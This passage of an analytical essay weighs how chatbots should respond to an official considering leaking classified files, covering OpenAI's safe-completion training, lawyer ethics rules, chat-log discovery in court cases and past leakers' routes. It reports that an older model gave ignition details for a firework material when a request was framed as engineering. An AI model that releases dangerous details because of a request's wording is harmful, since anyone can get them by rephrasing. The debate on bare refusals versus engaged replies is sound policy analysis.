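OpenAI's research gives some support to replacing bare refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a training method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Earlier models learned to either answer or refuse a request, which made them sensitive to wording. The older model o3 gave full technical details for igniting a firework material at a distance when the question sounded like an engineering exercise, but refused when a user asked for the same details in slightly more suspicious language.

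The newer method judges the reply instead. In the reinforcement learning stage, where a model learns from scores on its own answers, each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*.

An answer can count as helpful if it does what the user asked, or if it explains a refusal and offers useful alternatives. With invented scores, replies to the official might come out like this:

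| Reply | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Penalties, lawful channels and questions | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| The same, with some hints on avoiding detection | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| A full plan for the leak | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Because the scores are multiplied, the full plan scores zero however useful she finds it, and the bare refusal scores low even though it is perfectly safe. OpenAI also changed the policy behind the safety score for illicit requests. The score used to depend on whether the user wanted advice on wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. A model may therefore give a broad overview of how car thieves work but no usable instructions.

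Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. They compared two smaller models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5. In the smaller models, the new training made replies safer when the user's intent was ambiguous. Safety was otherwise about the same, except for a small decline on malicious requests for illicit help. On malicious prompts, the helpfulness of safe replies rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, where one point is roughly the difference between a bare refusal and a reply that explains the risks.

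Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair of models, they rated 90 percent of the new model's replies safe, against 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 percent; the rest were ties.

These results weaken the idea that a developer must choose between safety and a useful reply. They are much weaker evidence on whether refusals push leakers toward riskier ways of disclosing secrets, because reviewers judged the text and nobody tracked what users did next. The official might not change plans even after getting a reply that a reviewer finds safe and helpful.

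Under the policy, the model should still disengage with a courteous refusal if a user states a clear intent to do harm, such as blowing up a building, even when the information would otherwise be allowed. This rule might cover an official who says she will post the files, though she would say she wants to stop harm. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a later technique with a similar compromise, which keeps the refusal but steers its wording towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

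An assistant can refuse a request and still give warnings and advice. In one example from OpenAI's October 2025 rules, a user says he is considering joining ISIS. The approved reply tells him that ISIS is a designated terrorist organisation, warns him of serious legal consequences and suggests that he talk to someone he trusts. It would be strange to tell an official who is considering a leak less than that.

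### The lawyer's rule

Lawyers have long had to advise clients who may be about to break the law. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.2(d), a template for state rules, lets a lawyer explain the legal consequences of a crime or fraud but not assist in it. The lawyer may also help the client make a good-faith effort to find out what the law means.

The official comment on the rule, quoted by Mondaq, distinguishes legal analysis of questionable conduct from "recommending the means by which a crime or fraud might be committed with impunity". It adds that a lawyer does not become a party to a crime just because a client uses the lawyer's advice to commit it. Under California's similar version, lawyers need not avoid such conversations and may analyse both the risk of breaking the law and the possible punishments, according to Daily Journal's *Client transgressions*. Kansas Courts' *Rule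 1.2* adds a duty that would suit a chatbot. A lawyer who knows a client expects forbidden help must explain the limits on the help they can give.

Information alone can help someone do wrong, so saying that one gave only information is not a sufficient defence. *Counseling or Assisting Illegality or Fraud* discusses whether a lawyer breaks the rule by giving information while knowing that the client will act on it. The classic illustration is Robert Traver's novel *Anatomy of a Murder* (1958), in which a defence lawyer explains the available legal defences before asking his client what happened, and the client then gives an account that fits one of them. Likewise, an official who learns that the channel for "urgent" concerns excludes policy disagreements could present such a disagreement as a serious abuse. Few people would conclude from such cases that lawyers should stop explaining the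 law.

The three sets of rules agree on most of the engaged reply and differ on one part of it:

| Part of the reply | OpenAI, October 2025 | Askell and Carlsmith | ABA rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Allowed | Supported | Allowed |
| Lawful channels | Allowed | Supported | Allowed |
| Why a newspaper is less dangerous than a dump | Probably forbidden | Left to judgement | Unclear; recommending the newspaper is probably forbidden |
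| Getting files out or avoiding detection | Forbidden | Probably declined | Forbidden |

A lawyer is also better placed than a chatbot to have this conversation. The lawyer knows who the client is, can test the client's story over several meetings, and can lose a licence for assisting a crime. The client's confidences have a legal protection that chats with an AI generally lack. The rule shows that a profession can separate explaining a crime from assisting one, but not that a chatbot could do so as reliably.

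### Is advice on a lesser wrong a way of taking part in it?

The main objection to guidance is that an adviser who steers someone from a worse crime to a lesser one has still contributed to a crime. Catholic moral theologians have argued about this for centuries. Alphonsus Liguori, writing in the eighteenth century, held that one may persuade a person to commit a lesser wrong if that person is already determined to commit a greater one.

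The Vatican took a stricter view of a harm-reduction project in 1999. The Sisters of Charity, a Catholic order that ran a hospital in Sydney, had agreed to operate a trial room where nurses would supervise people injecting drugs. The Vatican's doctrinal office told them to withdraw because, despite their good intentions, running the room would involve them too closely in drug abuse. The Uniting Church, a Protestant denomination, took over the project, and the room opened in 2001.

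The objection is convincing against operational help, because an assistant that edits the files or writes to the newspaper has done part of the leak, even if the official was already determined to go ahead. It is weak against most of the engaged reply, because telling someone the penalty for a crime, asking how she knows she is right, or directing her to a lawful channel contributes nothing to the crime.

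Liguori's condition is hard to meet in the remaining comparison, between the newspaper and the dump. The lesser wrong is an improvement only if the official would otherwise commit the greater one, and a chatbot has only her word that she would. People also announce plans they half hope someone will talk them out of. If she would have stopped, the comparison may have given her a more respectable way to go ahead, and the informant in the two pages the newspaper prints has a fair complaint against the assistant.

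An assistant can reduce this problem by comparing posting the files with going to a newspaper only after an official has said that she will post them, and by presenting the comparison as a warning about posting. Telling her "Posting everything will endanger the people named in it" gives her a reason not to post everything, whatever she does next, while "Take it to a newspaper instead" recommends a crime. Critics can reply that she will decide to go to a newspaper after hearing either sentence, and some officials will. But the warning is also true and useful for an official who then decides to do nothing, which makes it much easier to defend than the recommendation.

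## The case for sending people straight to a human adviser

When a chatbot asks the official how she knows a programme is illegal, her answer goes onto a company's servers. Some people who support whistleblowers therefore consider a long conversation with a chatbot risky, however good its advice. In *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots*, Halgand-Mishra (2026) tells anyone considering releasing sensitive information in the public interest to avoid chatbots and speak to an expert lawyer. She runs The Signals Network, a non-profit that has supported hundreds of whistleblowers and journalists' sources.

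Halgand-Mishra cites a Stanford study that found six large American AI companies use chats to train their models by default. Courts have begun ordering people and companies to hand over chats, and a whistleblower's chat does not necessarily become privileged when she shows it to her lawyer. Halgand-Mishra also recalls that in the mid-2000s Yahoo helped the Chinese government identify activists, who then went to prison.

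However, several whistleblowers recently approached her own organisation, The Signals Network, because ChatGPT had recommended it. She worries about how much they had typed into the chatbot first. Chatbots can evidently already refer people to human advisers, and some people follow the suggestion, but it is unknown how many others ignored it.

### Who can read the conversation

In May 2025 a magistrate judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations, including ones it would otherwise have deleted. That duty ended in September, but the court also ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations suing it a sample of 20 million anonymised logs. In January 2026 a district judge upheld the order to hand over the logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

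This order is a fairly small threat to a would-be leaker. The law firm Anderson Kill describes the sample as a very small part of the billions of logs OpenAI holds. The sample covers consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, and OpenAI removed identifying information. A detailed account of a secret programme could still reveal who wrote it, but the plaintiffs are looking for copied news articles.

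A demand aimed at one person is more dangerous. In a *Washington Post* review, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) report that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to authorities in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. That is still a tiny share of its hundreds of millions of users. Police more often read chats on the suspect's own phone, frequently because the suspect agrees to a search.

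### Whether the law protects a chat

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get legal advice. The first American ruling on whether it covers a chat with a public AI tool about a pending criminal investigation came in the case of Bradley Heppner, a financial executive accused of fraud. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Claude, on his own initiative, to prepare about 31 documents on possible defences. FBI agents found them when they searched his home.

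Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, ruled that prosecutors could read Heppner's chats with Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, and that was enough to defeat the claim of privilege. The chats were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect them and to disclose personal data in connection with disputes, even without a subpoena. Sharing the chats with his lawyers later could not make them privileged. The judge left open whether Claude might have counted as the lawyers' agent if they had told Heppner to use it.

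A jury convicted Heppner in May, as Eslinger reported in *Ex-Beneficient CEO Convicted In $150M Shell Co. Fraud* (2026). He was still awaiting sentence in late October, according to Kelly's *GWG’s Heppner hires Puff Daddy’s attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* (2026).

Civil courts have been more protective. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes four rulings from the first half of 2026 that treated people's AI chats as work product (material prepared for litigation, which the other side usually cannot demand). In one, a woman suing her former employer for discrimination and retaliation could withhold the ChatGPT material she had used to draft her filings. In another, a New York judge blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for a man's entire account, and thought it "entirely reasonable" to expect some privacy from such tools. The civil judges said Heppner's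 case was different because he was a criminal defendant who had lawyers and had used Claude without telling them.

These rulings give the official little comfort, because she is not preparing for a lawsuit. The Employer Handbook's *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate* draws a similar distinction for ordinary employees. Someone still in the job who types names, dates and her manager's statements into an AI tool may create a factual account that the employer can later demand. The rulings are also all trial-court decisions, which other judges need not follow, and lawyers still disagree about whether Rakoff was right.

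A chat could also become evidence against the official. Section 793 punishes willful disclosure. If she reads in a chat that giving the files to a reporter is a crime, and gives them to one the next day, prosecutors have good evidence that she knew what she was doing. Harm-reduction guidance creates this risk because it needs a blunt warning to be useful. But a refusal leaves evidence too, because her first message already contains the plan.

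### Chat logs in prosecutions

Waldvogel and De Vynck found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years, and the true number is probably higher because police and litigants do not present everything they collect. One defendant was Ryan Schaefer, a Missouri student suspected of damaging 17 cars. At about 3:47 a.m. on the day of the incident, he asked ChatGPT how much trouble he was in and whether anyone could know it was him. He let the police search his phone, and they arrested him based on those messages. He pleaded guilty to felony property damage and received five years' probation in July 2026.

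Patrick Yaroch's position was closer to the official's, although he was a thief and not a leaker. He was a supervisor in the FBI's counterintelligence division who took cryptocurrency from wallets connected to investigations. TechRadar's *FBI agent accused of stealing $1 million in crypto* reported that he had confessed to a colleague and said he acted out of frustration that the FBI had done nothing about the accounts. Investigators then found chats on his phone asking ChatGPT how to invest a million dollars and how to move to the European Union. According to The Block's *Ex-FBI agent pleads guilty to stealing $2.47 million in crypto* (2026), he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and money laundering in November, and the court will sentence him on 4 March 2027.

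Yaroch's chats undercut his account of his motive. Motive would also matter to a leaker who wants a judge to believe that she acted for the public. But no leak prosecution appears to have rested on AI chats so far. The FBI's affidavit against the CIA contractor arrested in October cites phone records, database logs, badge swipes and e-mails, as The Straits Times reported in *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend's Substack* (2026). Investigators with records like these may not need a chat to identify a leaker, and would find it more useful for proving what she intended.

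### What a human adviser can offer

A lawyer's main advantage is privilege, but it does not cover a client who uses the lawyer's advice to commit a crime. The official can safely ask whether giving files to a reporter would be illegal and what else she could do. If she asks how to get the files out of the building, a court could order the lawyer to reveal the conversation. Privilege also depends on a lawyer being involved, so anyone who calls a support group should first ask whether she is speaking to a lawyer or to someone who works for one.

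Some American lawyers in this field hold a security clearance, but they still cannot hear everything, because the agency must also accept that the lawyer needs the information. The government also controls who gets a clearance. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the clearance of Mark Zaid, who has represented many intelligence whistleblowers, to be revoked. A federal judge blocked the revocation that December.

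An experienced adviser may also know the particular agency. The official can look up the statutory deadlines herself, but a lawyer who has taken three complaints to the same inspector general knows how that office interprets "urgent" and what to do when it stops answering. A lawyer can also approach Congress for her, as the employee's lawyer tried to do in the complaint about Tulsi Gabbard.

In Britain, the charity Protect runs a free and confidential advice line for people worried about wrongdoing at work. Its advisers can explain the law and who might receive a disclosure, but they have no special right to hear official secrets. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords reasoned that a former MI5 officer who had given documents to a newspaper would have needed official permission to disclose protected information even to his own lawyer. A caller from an intelligence agency therefore has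 to describe her problem in general terms. She might say that she believes a surveillance operation lacks a warrant and that her manager has dismissed the concern, without identifying the operation or its target. The adviser could then tell her about the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees official surveillance and may lawfully receive the details.

### People who never reach an adviser

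Schaefer typed his question when no advice line was likely to be open. People use chatbots partly because they are free, immediate and feel anonymous, while a private lawyer may charge by the hour and wants a name. Calling a lawyer also leaves a phone record. Privilege protects what the caller says, but generally not the fact that she called. A frightened official may reasonably feel safer using the chatbot, even if it is not safer.

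Free services have limited staff. Halgand-Mishra reports that the number of people contacting The Signals Network rose by 268 percent in 2025, while the number it supported almost doubled. The share of people who got support therefore fell to a little over half its earlier level (2 divided by 3.68 is 0.54). Some of the new contacts may have been outside the group's remit, perhaps because a chatbot sent them to the wrong place. Either way, a referral was less likely to lead to help than a year before, and early figures for 2026 showed the same growth in demand.

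The earlier example of 100 determined users shows how much this matters. Suppose that, of every 100 who do talk to an adviser, 60 stop or use a lawful channel, 30 go to a careful outlet and 10 take a careless route. With the same harm scores as before, they cause 80 units of harm, against 155 under engagement and 220 under refusal. Suppose also that people who get only a referral and never reach an adviser behave as if the chatbot had refused them. The totals, again invented, are:

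| Reply | 20 of 100 reach an adviser | 50 of 100 reach an adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Referral alone | 192 | 150 |
| Guidance and a referral | 140 | 117.5 |

On these numbers, a referral alone does better than guidance alone only if at least 47 of the 100 people reach an adviser. Combining the two does better than either alone, because the people who never call have still heard the warnings. Guidance might make some users feel they no longer need a lawyer, but the combination would do better even if it sent only seven people to an adviser and a referral alone sent 50.

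The result depends on guidance changing what people do. In the less favourable version of the example, engagement moves only three people off careless routes and causes 223 units of harm. A referral alone is then better than guidance alone even if nobody calls, and it is better than the combination as long as it sends at least as many people to an adviser as the combination does. The table leaves out the harm that a longer log could do to the official, which also counts against guidance.

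### What the first reply should contain

A bare referral probably feels like a refusal when it gives the official nothing to do next. When prosecutors in Heppner's case asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it said it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting a qualified attorney. That answer is accurate, but it does not tell a user what kind of lawyer to call or warn her about the chat log. ChatGPT did better when one of Halgand-Mishra's colleagues posed as a whistleblower and asked if it was safe to discuss her case. It warned her that the company might store and review the conversation and that the chat was "not an attorney-client relationship". However, the colleague had to ask first, and someone who has not thought about the risk will not know to ask.

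The warning about the log therefore needs to come first, before any question that invites details. If the official writes that she plans to post the files this weekend, a good early handover might read:

> It's safer not to type names, documents or details of the programme here, because the company may keep this chat, a court can order it to hand the chat over, and you don't have the protection you'd have with a lawyer. I won't help you release the files, because that could mean years in prison for you and could get people hurt. You can still raise this lawfully. If you're in the US, you could look for a lawyer who handles security clearance and whistleblower cases; some non-profits offer this for free. You could start by saying what kind of agency you work for, whether you've reported the problem and how soon you might act. I'd leave out anything classified until the lawyer explains how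 to share it lawfully. Can you wait until you've had that conversation? If you don't want to call anyone, I can go through the lawful options with you here, without the details.

Telling her what to say at the start of the call makes it easier to call, and if she tells the adviser how soon she might act, that helps a busy service decide whom to call back first. The offer to continue the conversation gives people who will not call more than a refusal and a phone number.

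Halgand-Mishra also recommends encrypted apps such as Signal. That is sensible for talking to a lawyer, but the same advice would help the official hide an illegal approach to a reporter, so an assistant could leave that advice to the adviser.

Her argument also suggests a change to the longer, engaged reply. Its questions about the official's evidence might make her reconsider, but she does not need to type the answers, so the assistant can ask her to think them over and discuss them with the lawyer. The assistant could not then challenge a weak answer, which is a real loss if she never calls the lawyer.

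## What leakers did when they were turned away

Many people who disclosed secrets had first taken their concern to somebody who did nothing. Their next steps are the closest thing to evidence of displacement among real leakers. But their situation differs from the official's, because managers, senators and reporters, rather than a chatbot, turned them away.

### Where ordinary whistleblowers go next

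Whistleblowers who first report inside their organisation tend to go outside it later. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most commonly intelligence (six cases). Half of the whistleblowers (15) made their first report outside the organisation, and at least 25 (83 percent) made their last one outside, so at least ten started inside and finished outside.

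The ten may have moved to a riskier route, as this suggests, or simply to somebody with the power to act. "Outside" includes regulators as well as websites that post whatever they receive.

Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017), in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, separate these recipients. They used notes that advisers at the British charity Public Concern at Work, now called Protect, had made on 1,000 people who phoned its advice line in 2009 and 2010. Of these callers, 868 had already raised their concern with somebody. The notes recorded up to four attempts each:

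| Attempt | People | Inside the organisation | Outside it | Trade union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 868 | 89.6% | 8.6% | 1.7% |
| Second | 484 | 72.3% | 23.8% | 3.9% |
| Third | 142 | 59.9% | 35.9% | 4.2% |
| Fourth | 22 | 45.5% | 50.0% | 4.5% |

Most people who raised their concern again stayed inside the organisation. They went to a manager or a specialist team such as internal audit, or filed a formal grievance. Those who went outside mostly chose a regulator or a body such as a professional association, the police or a charity. Hardly anyone went to the press. Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich's *Whistleblowing*, an earlier report on the same callers, counts six approaches to the media among 1,514 reports of a concern.

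Going outside the organization also seemed to work better. At the second attempt, 59 percent of the callers who had gone to a regulator thought it had stopped the wrongdoing or was investigating seriously, compared with 13 percent of those who had gone to higher management. The regulator figure is based on only 32 people.

Americans who report financial fraud follow a similar path from their employer to a lawful channel, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays for good tips. In 2021, 75 percent of the insiders who won awards from the Commission had reported internally first, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing rules. The figure leaves out insiders who won no award, and it is dated. *Going Dark(er)* (Platt, 2023) found that the Commission dropped the statistic from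 its 2022 report without explanation.

The official has fewer places to go. A nurse whose manager ignores her can approach a regulator, and British law protects her if she does. Once the inspector general and the intelligence committees have failed the official, almost no one else she could tell is legally allowed to know. Vandekerckhove and Phillips suggest that whistleblowers look for a more independent listener at each attempt, and for an intelligence official that may well be a reporter. The advice-line data provide little evidence on this, because central government and the armed services each supplied less than 1 percent of the callers.

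### Manning and Snowden: when a journalist does not respond

Of the well-known cases, Chelsea Manning's best fits the claim that turning leakers away pushes them toward riskier disclosure. Manning, who had been a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, described her attempts to reach the press in a statement to her court-martial in February 2013. In January 2010, while home on leave with copies of two military databases, she telephoned the *Washington Post*. A reporter told her that the paper would need to see the material and that senior editors would have to decide. Manning felt that the reporter did not take her seriously. She then left a message with the *New York Times*, but nobody called back. She considered visiting *Politico*'s offices, but the weather was bad. On 3 February she sent the files to WikiLeaks, which later published some of her material with informants' names still in it.

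On this account, the rebuffs led Manning to a route that was worse for people named in the files. But she had been following WikiLeaks since the previous November, before the newspapers turned her away. Prosecutors argued that she was already working for it by then, although the judge acquitted her of the charge that depended on that early date. Over the next few months she also sent WikiLeaks a video of a helicopter attack and about 250,000 diplomatic cables, without trying a newspaper again. The first rebuffs may have put her off newspapers for good, or she may not have needed one now that WikiLeaks was accepting her files.

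The army also rebuffed Manning. When she told her superiors that the Iraqi police had detained 15 people for printing criticism of the government, they told her to drop it. The rebuff cannot explain why she chose WikiLeaks, because she had already sent it the first files.

Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), also failed at his first attempt. In *No Place to Hide* (2014), the journalist Glenn Greenwald says that Snowden wrote to him anonymously in December 2012 and asked him to set up encrypted e-mail. Greenwald kept putting it off. *Snitches Get Stitches* (Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) attributes the delay to his finding the software too annoying to use. Snowden then contacted Laura Poitras, a documentary film-maker, and she brought Greenwald in.

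Snowden was rebuffed again a few months later. He wanted the *Washington Post* to publish a full set of NSA slides within 72 hours, but Barton Gellman, who was reporting the story for the paper, would not guarantee it. Snowden turned back to Greenwald, who was then writing for the *Guardian*. The two rebuffs changed which journalist got the material first, but they did not make Snowden more careless in how he disclosed it. Although he had the skill to post everything himself, each time he went to another professional who would choose what to publish.

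In Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues' mathematical model of whistleblowing, a source approaches a reporter, and the game ends if the reporter does not trust the source. Manning and Snowden both carried on. But their cases are poor evidence for harm-reduction guidance, because neither of them lacked the advice that an engaged reply contains. Manning already preferred an American newspaper to WikiLeaks, and Snowden already wanted a journalist to select from his files. Their attempts to make contact failed for practical reasons, and an engaged reply deliberately gives no help with those. A better-staffed news desk would probably have done more to protect the informants in Manning's files than a better conversation about the Espionage Act.

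After Snowden's disclosures, many newspapers tried to fix the problem by setting up supposedly secure ways to receive documents, but Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues judged the accompanying instructions inadequate and even hazardous.

### Ellsberg and Drake: when officials do not act

Daniel Ellsberg had worked on the Pentagon Papers, the secret Vietnam War study, and began copying them in October 1969. He wanted Congress to publish them. In his memoir *Secrets* (2002), he describes giving much of the study to William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Fulbright asked the Defense Department to release it, the department refused, and he went no further. In January 1971 another senator, George McGovern, seemed willing to help, then declined. Ellsberg approached Neil Sheehan of the *New York Times* that March.

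The senators' refusals led Ellsberg to the newspapers, a far more public route. Whether it was riskier depends on who bears the risk. Ellsberg faced charges that carried up to 115 years in prison, until a judge dismissed the case over government misconduct. But although he had given Fulbright the volumes on secret peace negotiations, he withheld them from the newspapers because he did not want to disrupt the talks. People abroad who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence were therefore about as safe as before.

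Ellsberg also lost an outlet partway through, when a court ordered the *Times* to stop publishing in June 1971. He gave copies to the *Washington Post*, and when the government tried to stop the *Post* too, he supplied other papers. He switched at once, but to other careful outlets. He had plenty to choose from, and he had spent over a year thinking about what should stay secret.

Thomas Drake, a senior official at the NSA, tried official channels for even longer. From late 2001 he objected to the agency's warrantless surveillance and to a costly data project called Trailblazer. In an interview for the *Frontline* documentary *United States of Secrets* (2014), he recalls taking his concerns to his superior and to the agency's lawyers, who told him the White House had approved the surveillance. He also spoke to congressional investigators and was a main witness in an inquiry by the Pentagon's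 inspector general. The inquiry produced a classified report, but little seemed to change. Drake then began writing to Siobhan Gorman, a reporter at the *Baltimore Sun*, who published articles on the agency's problems in 2006.

Drake has always said that he gave Gorman nothing classified. Prosecutors charged him with keeping secret documents, not with passing them to her, and in 2011 they dropped all ten felony charges in return for his guilty plea to a misdemeanour. Going to Gorman was more public than his earlier route and much more dangerous for him, but there is no sign that it endangered anybody else.

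Ellsberg waited about 16 months between going to Fulbright and going to Sheehan, and Drake complained internally for about four years. Manning waited only days after the newspapers failed to respond. This difference fits the idea that people who spend a long time in official channels leak more carefully, but Manning was also 22 and in the middle of a war, and three people are too few to separate these explanations.

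A rebuff can also influence people who only hear about it. Snowden has said that without Drake's example there would have been no Edward Snowden. He saw from Drake's prosecution what could happen to an employee who complained through the proper channels first. A chatbot could not have undone that by talking to Snowden, but it would have had to mention Drake's case to describe the inspector general's procedure honestly.

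### People who went straight to a foreign state

Advocates of the displacement claim worry most that leakers who are refused help will go to a foreign embassy. Nathan Laatsch seems to have approached a foreign government without being refused help first. He was an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division, which watches for employees who might disclose secrets. In March 2025 he e-mailed a friendly foreign government, wrote that he found the Trump administration's actions "extremely disturbing", and offered it classified material. An FBI agent replied, posing as a representative of that government. Laatsch left a thumb drive in a park in Arlington, Virginia, with nine documents containing information marked up to Top Secret.

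ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* reports that he pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026. A judge will sentence him on 27 January 2027, and he could receive life in prison. Gokmen's *Ex-US government official pleads guilty to sharing classified info* (2026) reports that he wanted citizenship of the foreign country and said he did not need "material compensation".

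Public accounts of the case mention no earlier complaint, no approach to a newspaper and no adviser who refused to talk to him. An inspector general would probably have rejected a complaint from him as a disagreement about policy. He could have taken his objections to a reporter, but he went to a foreign government first. Guidance might still have helped him, because Section 794 makes no exception for friendly countries, and someone who sees his disclosure as a protest may not know that.

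The case of Juan Joseph, an IT contractor who worked for MI5 until 2020, is harder to classify. MI5 ended his contract after he showed signs of mental illness. LBC's *Ex-MI5 employee made ‘highly disturbing’ claims of rape and torture, court told* reported that he lodged four grievances and that MI5 investigated his claim of racist remarks and rejected it. Henrys's *Disgruntled MI5 worker contacted foreign power amid assault claim, court told* reported that in August 2024 a judge refused to let him start a private prosecution over an alleged assault at work. That November he emailed sensitive information to the High Court's administrative office and copied in an address linked to a foreign state. In December he flew to Latvia and tried to arrange a meeting at another country's embassy.

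Joseph's employer and a court both turned him away, but no adviser is known to have done so. His case does not clearly show that refusals push leakers toward riskier disclosures. He contacted the foreign state in the same message as the court, so he had not given up on official channels. He had also made similar disclosures before, for which prosecutors did not charge him.

Above all, he was very ill. In March 2026 a jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity. The Central Criminal Court's *R -v- Juan Joseph* (2026) records that he had paranoid schizophrenia and did not know that what he was doing was wrong. In April the judge sent him to Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, under a restriction order with no fixed end. A reply designed to help someone weigh the consequences would probably have had little effect on him.

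Simon Finch's case is closer to what the displacement claim predicts. He had worked on weapons systems for the Ministry of Defence and its contractors, and he believed that the police, health authorities and some former employers had treated him unjustly. Civil Service World's *Former civil servant jailed for leaking highly sensitive military information* describes how he wrote down secret details of weapons from memory to address these grievances. In 2018 he told people by e-mail that he had sent the details to foreign and hostile states. Institutions that he felt had failed him seem to have provoked him into the worst kind of disclosure. However, his complaint was about his own treatment, and nothing in the weapons files would have proved it. The official, by contrast, wants to expose a programme, so she has a reason to prefer a recipient who will tell the public.

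### The people who stopped

All of these histories are flawed as evidence because they leave out people who gave up after a manager or reporter turned them away. Those people do not stand trial, write memoirs or appear on lists of notable whistleblowers. If 99 out of 100 gave up, the public record would contain only the one who did not, and that case would seem to prove that refusal pushes people toward riskier disclosures.

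Testing the displacement claim requires knowing what share of refused people go on to leak carelessly. Case histories instead show what share of leakers had been refused, which can be high even if refusal has no effect. Suppose 1,000 officials take a concern to a manager, and managers refuse to help 800 of them and help the other 200. If 2 percent of each group later leaks, 16 of the leakers will have been refused and four will have been helped. Refused officials will then make up 80 percent of leakers, even though refusal made them no more likely to leak.

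If a rebuff instead discourages people, so that only 1 percent of those whom managers ignore go on to leak, that group will produce eight leakers and the other group the same four. Two thirds of the leakers will still have been rebuffed, even though rebuffs now halve the rate of leaking.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that they sampled only successful cases, most of them famous. To compensate, they collected information on colleagues who knew of the wrongdoing and stayed silent, but it was too patchy to publish. The Securities and Exchange Commission's figure has the same fault, because it describes people who won awards. In the 2022 financial year the agency made 103 awards and received about 12,300 tips, and neither number includes employees who gave up after talking to a manager.

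The advice-line data come closest to showing people who gave up. The number of callers who raised a concern fell from 868 at the first attempt to 484 at the second and 142 at the third. This drop may overstate how many gave up, because an adviser's notes end with the caller's last phone call and many callers may have carried on without phoning again. Public Concern at Work learned the final outcome in only 62 of its 1,000 cases. The sample also leaves out people whose first manager fixed the problem, since they had little reason to call.

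Vandekerckhove and Phillips describe an experiment that avoids some of this by asking everyone the same questions. Mansbach and Bachner (2010) gave Israeli nurses a written scenario about possible harm to patients and asked how willing they would be to report it at each successive level, up to the press. Their willingness fell at every step. This points towards people giving up rather than going further, but the experiment measured what nurses expected to do about an imaginary problem. A nurse who has just seen a manager suppress a real complaint may feel differently.

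Gaps in the records weaken the evidence for both refusal and engagement. The records omit officials who gave up after a refusal, which makes refusal look less effective than it was. They also omit officials whom a friend or a lawyer talked out of leaking, which understates the case for engagement.

### Rebuffs from employers and refusals from chatbots

Even a complete record of what people did after an employer rejected them would be an imperfect guide to what they do after a chatbot refuses to help, because an employer can also punish them. Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57 to 67 percent of their cases, depending on how the unclear cases are counted. Of the 331 callers in the advice-line sample who described how management responded to their first attempt, 29 percent had lost their jobs and only 7 percent had received support.

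Punishing employees who raise concerns can make them more determined. Rothschild and Miethe (1999) interviewed more than 200 American whistleblowers, and in a passage that Vandekerckhove and Phillips quote, they identify management's attempts to discredit or punish people as the main thing that made them "persistent resisters". Many had first told their manager about a problem and expected a solution. After the retaliation, they had less to lose, were surer that they were right, and wanted to clear their own names as well as stop the wrongdoing.

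An official whom a chatbot refuses to help still has her job, her manager still does not know that she is unhappy, and she can still go to the inspector general. She has lost a source of advice, but she can still give her documents to the same recipients. People rebuffed by an employer are therefore probably more likely to turn to riskier channels than people refused by a chatbot.

A chatbot's refusal could be worse in one respect than being ignored by a manager, because someone who asks a chatbot before speaking to anyone may not know of any lawful channel, and a blanket refusal doesn't tell her of one. An employee whose manager ignored her at least knows that she can report things, and may know whom to try next. The advice-line data cover few people who had not yet spoken to anyone, since only about 5 percent of callers phoned before raising their concern.

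Beri and Baker add that whistleblowers often seemed highly distressed, which probably impaired their decisions. This is their general impression rather than something they measured, though they cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers in which half reported stress-related health problems. An official who comes to a chatbot after months of reprisals may be in a poor state to compare disclosure routes by herself or to absorb a long reply about them, and most of that harm would have happened before the conversation began.

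Being turned away by a newspaper is a closer comparison to a chatbot's refusal, because a reporter who does not call back has not punished anyone. Manning and Snowden both tried another route after this happened to them, and only Manning's was more careless than the first. The comparison is still imperfect because a leaker might give the files to a reporter, whereas a chatbot is not supposed to receive them.

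The closest example of an adviser refusing to help a leaker comes from Ellsberg's memoir. Before the Pentagon Papers came out, he described his plans to a Harvard law professor, who interrupted to say that he could not take part in discussing a crime. Ellsberg was furious. He told the professor that the documents described crimes, and he left. The refusal did not stop him or make him careless, since the papers still reached the public through newspapers and without the volumes on the peace talks. However, he already had a plan and other people to talk to, which may not be true of someone confiding in a chatbot.

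## What people do when an AI refuses or an online route closes

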